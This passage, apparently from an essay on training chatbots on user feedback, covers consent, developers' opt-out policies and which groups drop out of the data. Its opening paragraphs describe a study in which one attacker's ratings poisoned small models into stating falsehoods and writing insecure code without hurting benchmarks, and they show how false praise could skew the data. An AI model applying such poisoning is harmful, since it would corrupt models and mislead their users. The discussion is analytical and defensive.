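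Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single user could manipulate a model through explicit ratings. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and vote the model's answers up or down, and the researchers mixed these votes with ordinary training data. A few hundred interactions were enough to make the model state invented facts, repeat false financial news or write insecure code. The effects also appeared in contexts unlike those the attacker had used. Performance on general benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would probably have missed the attack.

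The experiments trained two small open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and didn't involve any company's real system. In one set of experiments, malicious examples made up 10% of the training data, a far larger share than one person could supply to a popular chatbot. Hillel and colleagues doubt that honest feedback from other users would give enough protection, citing another team's finding that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share.

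They didn't test implicit cues. Errors in detecting cues might weaken such an attack, but real praise is so rare that a little false praise could matter. At the rates Peng and colleagues found, 100,000 follow-up messages would contain about 1,000 cases of praise. Adding 100 false ones would make them about 0.1% of the messages but 9% of the praise.

Developers could limit how much any one account contributes, although an attacker can open several accounts. They could also act on a complaint only when unrelated users agree, but this would discard the accountant's correction unless developers checked the tax rule. With reweighting, an attacker who passes for one of the learners in the earlier example would count ten times.

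### What users have agreed to

Unlike a user who clicks thumbs-down, someone who swears at a chatbot or closes the window may not intend to give feedback, so training on these reactions raises a question of consent.

Many users don't know enough to make that choice. In Grosse and Ebert's 2024 survey, 53.8% of regular users didn't know whether companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that companies didn't do this. 76.5% weren't sure whether they could opt out, and only 14.1% knew that they could. Awareness may have grown since then, but a default setting is weak evidence of consent from users who don't know it exists.

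The table summarises the main developers' rules for consumer accounts, as explained in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and a Microsoft privacy FAQ.

| Company | When it may train on conversations | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | Temporary chats |
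| Anthropic | If the user's settings allow it | Incognito chats |
| Google | While the "Keep activity" setting is on | Temporary chats |
| Microsoft | Unless the user opts out | Users under 18 or not signed in |

Anthropic describes its training setting as the user's choice. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company used to train on conversations only if users had turned the setting on. Under the terms that took effect on 25 September 2025, users have to turn it off to keep their conversations out of training.

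These rules cover whole conversations, including any complaints in them. Google's notice also lists interaction logs among the data that Google may use to improve its services and AI models. Such logs could record when someone stopped using the chatbot, although Google doesn't say that it trains on this information.

Companies may still use some conversations from users who have opted out of training. OpenAI and Anthropic may train on a conversation if the user rates an answer in it. If a Gemini user who has turned off "Keep activity" submits feedback, Google may also use the last 24 hours of that user's chats. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. OpenAI makes a similar exception for some sessions in its Trusted Access programs, which support sensitive work such as cybersecurity.

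As a result, the remaining data from people who opt out consists of conversations they rated and some that raised safety concerns, with few ordinary complaints. If users elsewhere also tend to give praise by clicking a button but type their criticism in the chat, as Lin and colleagues found with Bing Copilot, people who opt out will seem more satisfied than they are.

### Who disappears from the data

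The choice to opt out probably depends on what people discuss and how much they know about the settings, so opt-outs would bias the data as well as reduce it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally dissatisfied users ask about their health. If half of them opt out and nobody else does, health users' share of the complaints falls from 10% to about 5%. Giving the remaining 50 more weight could restore the 10% share, but they may care less about privacy than those who opted out, so a complaint such as "stop asking for my medical history" might still disappear altogether.

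Opting out can also remove feedback a user has already given. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that new conversations won't enter training after a user opts out, but Microsoft's rule also covers past conversations. If a bad answer drives someone to opt out, Microsoft therefore can't train on their complaint about it.

Company rules also exclude other groups. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on conversations from their business customers. Microsoft leaves out people who use Copilot through a work account. These rules protect employers' information, but they also exclude many accountants who would notice when a chatbot gets a tax rule wrong.

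In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, Microsoft justifies training on consumer data partly by the data's breadth and diversity, and gives colloquial phrases and local references as examples of what its models can learn. Yet according to its FAQ, it excludes users in Brazil, China (apart from Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam from training. There may be good legal reasons for this, but a model trained on the remaining conversations will have fewer chances to learn what people in those countries object to.

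These gaps multiply. The share of a group's failures that produces a usable complaint is roughly

$$s_g=a_g\,e_g\,d_g$$

where *a* is the share of conversations the developer may use, *e* is the probability of a complaint after a failure, and *d* is the probability that the detector finds it. In the earlier example, suppose these values are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 for the fluent speakers. For the learners, they are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.4, because many live in excluded countries and the detector handles their English less well. The fluent speakers' 100 failures then yield 27 usable complaints, and the learners' 100 failures yield about two. To restore the balance, the developer would have to count each of those two complaints about 56 times.

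A paid panel would be a better source for the learners' views. The developer could recruit people from every group, tell them exactly what it will record, and ask them afterwards whether each answer helped. This would provide the complaint rates needed for reweighting, with clearer consent. But panel members may behave differently when they know someone will read their messages, and people who never agree to that will be missing from the panel too.
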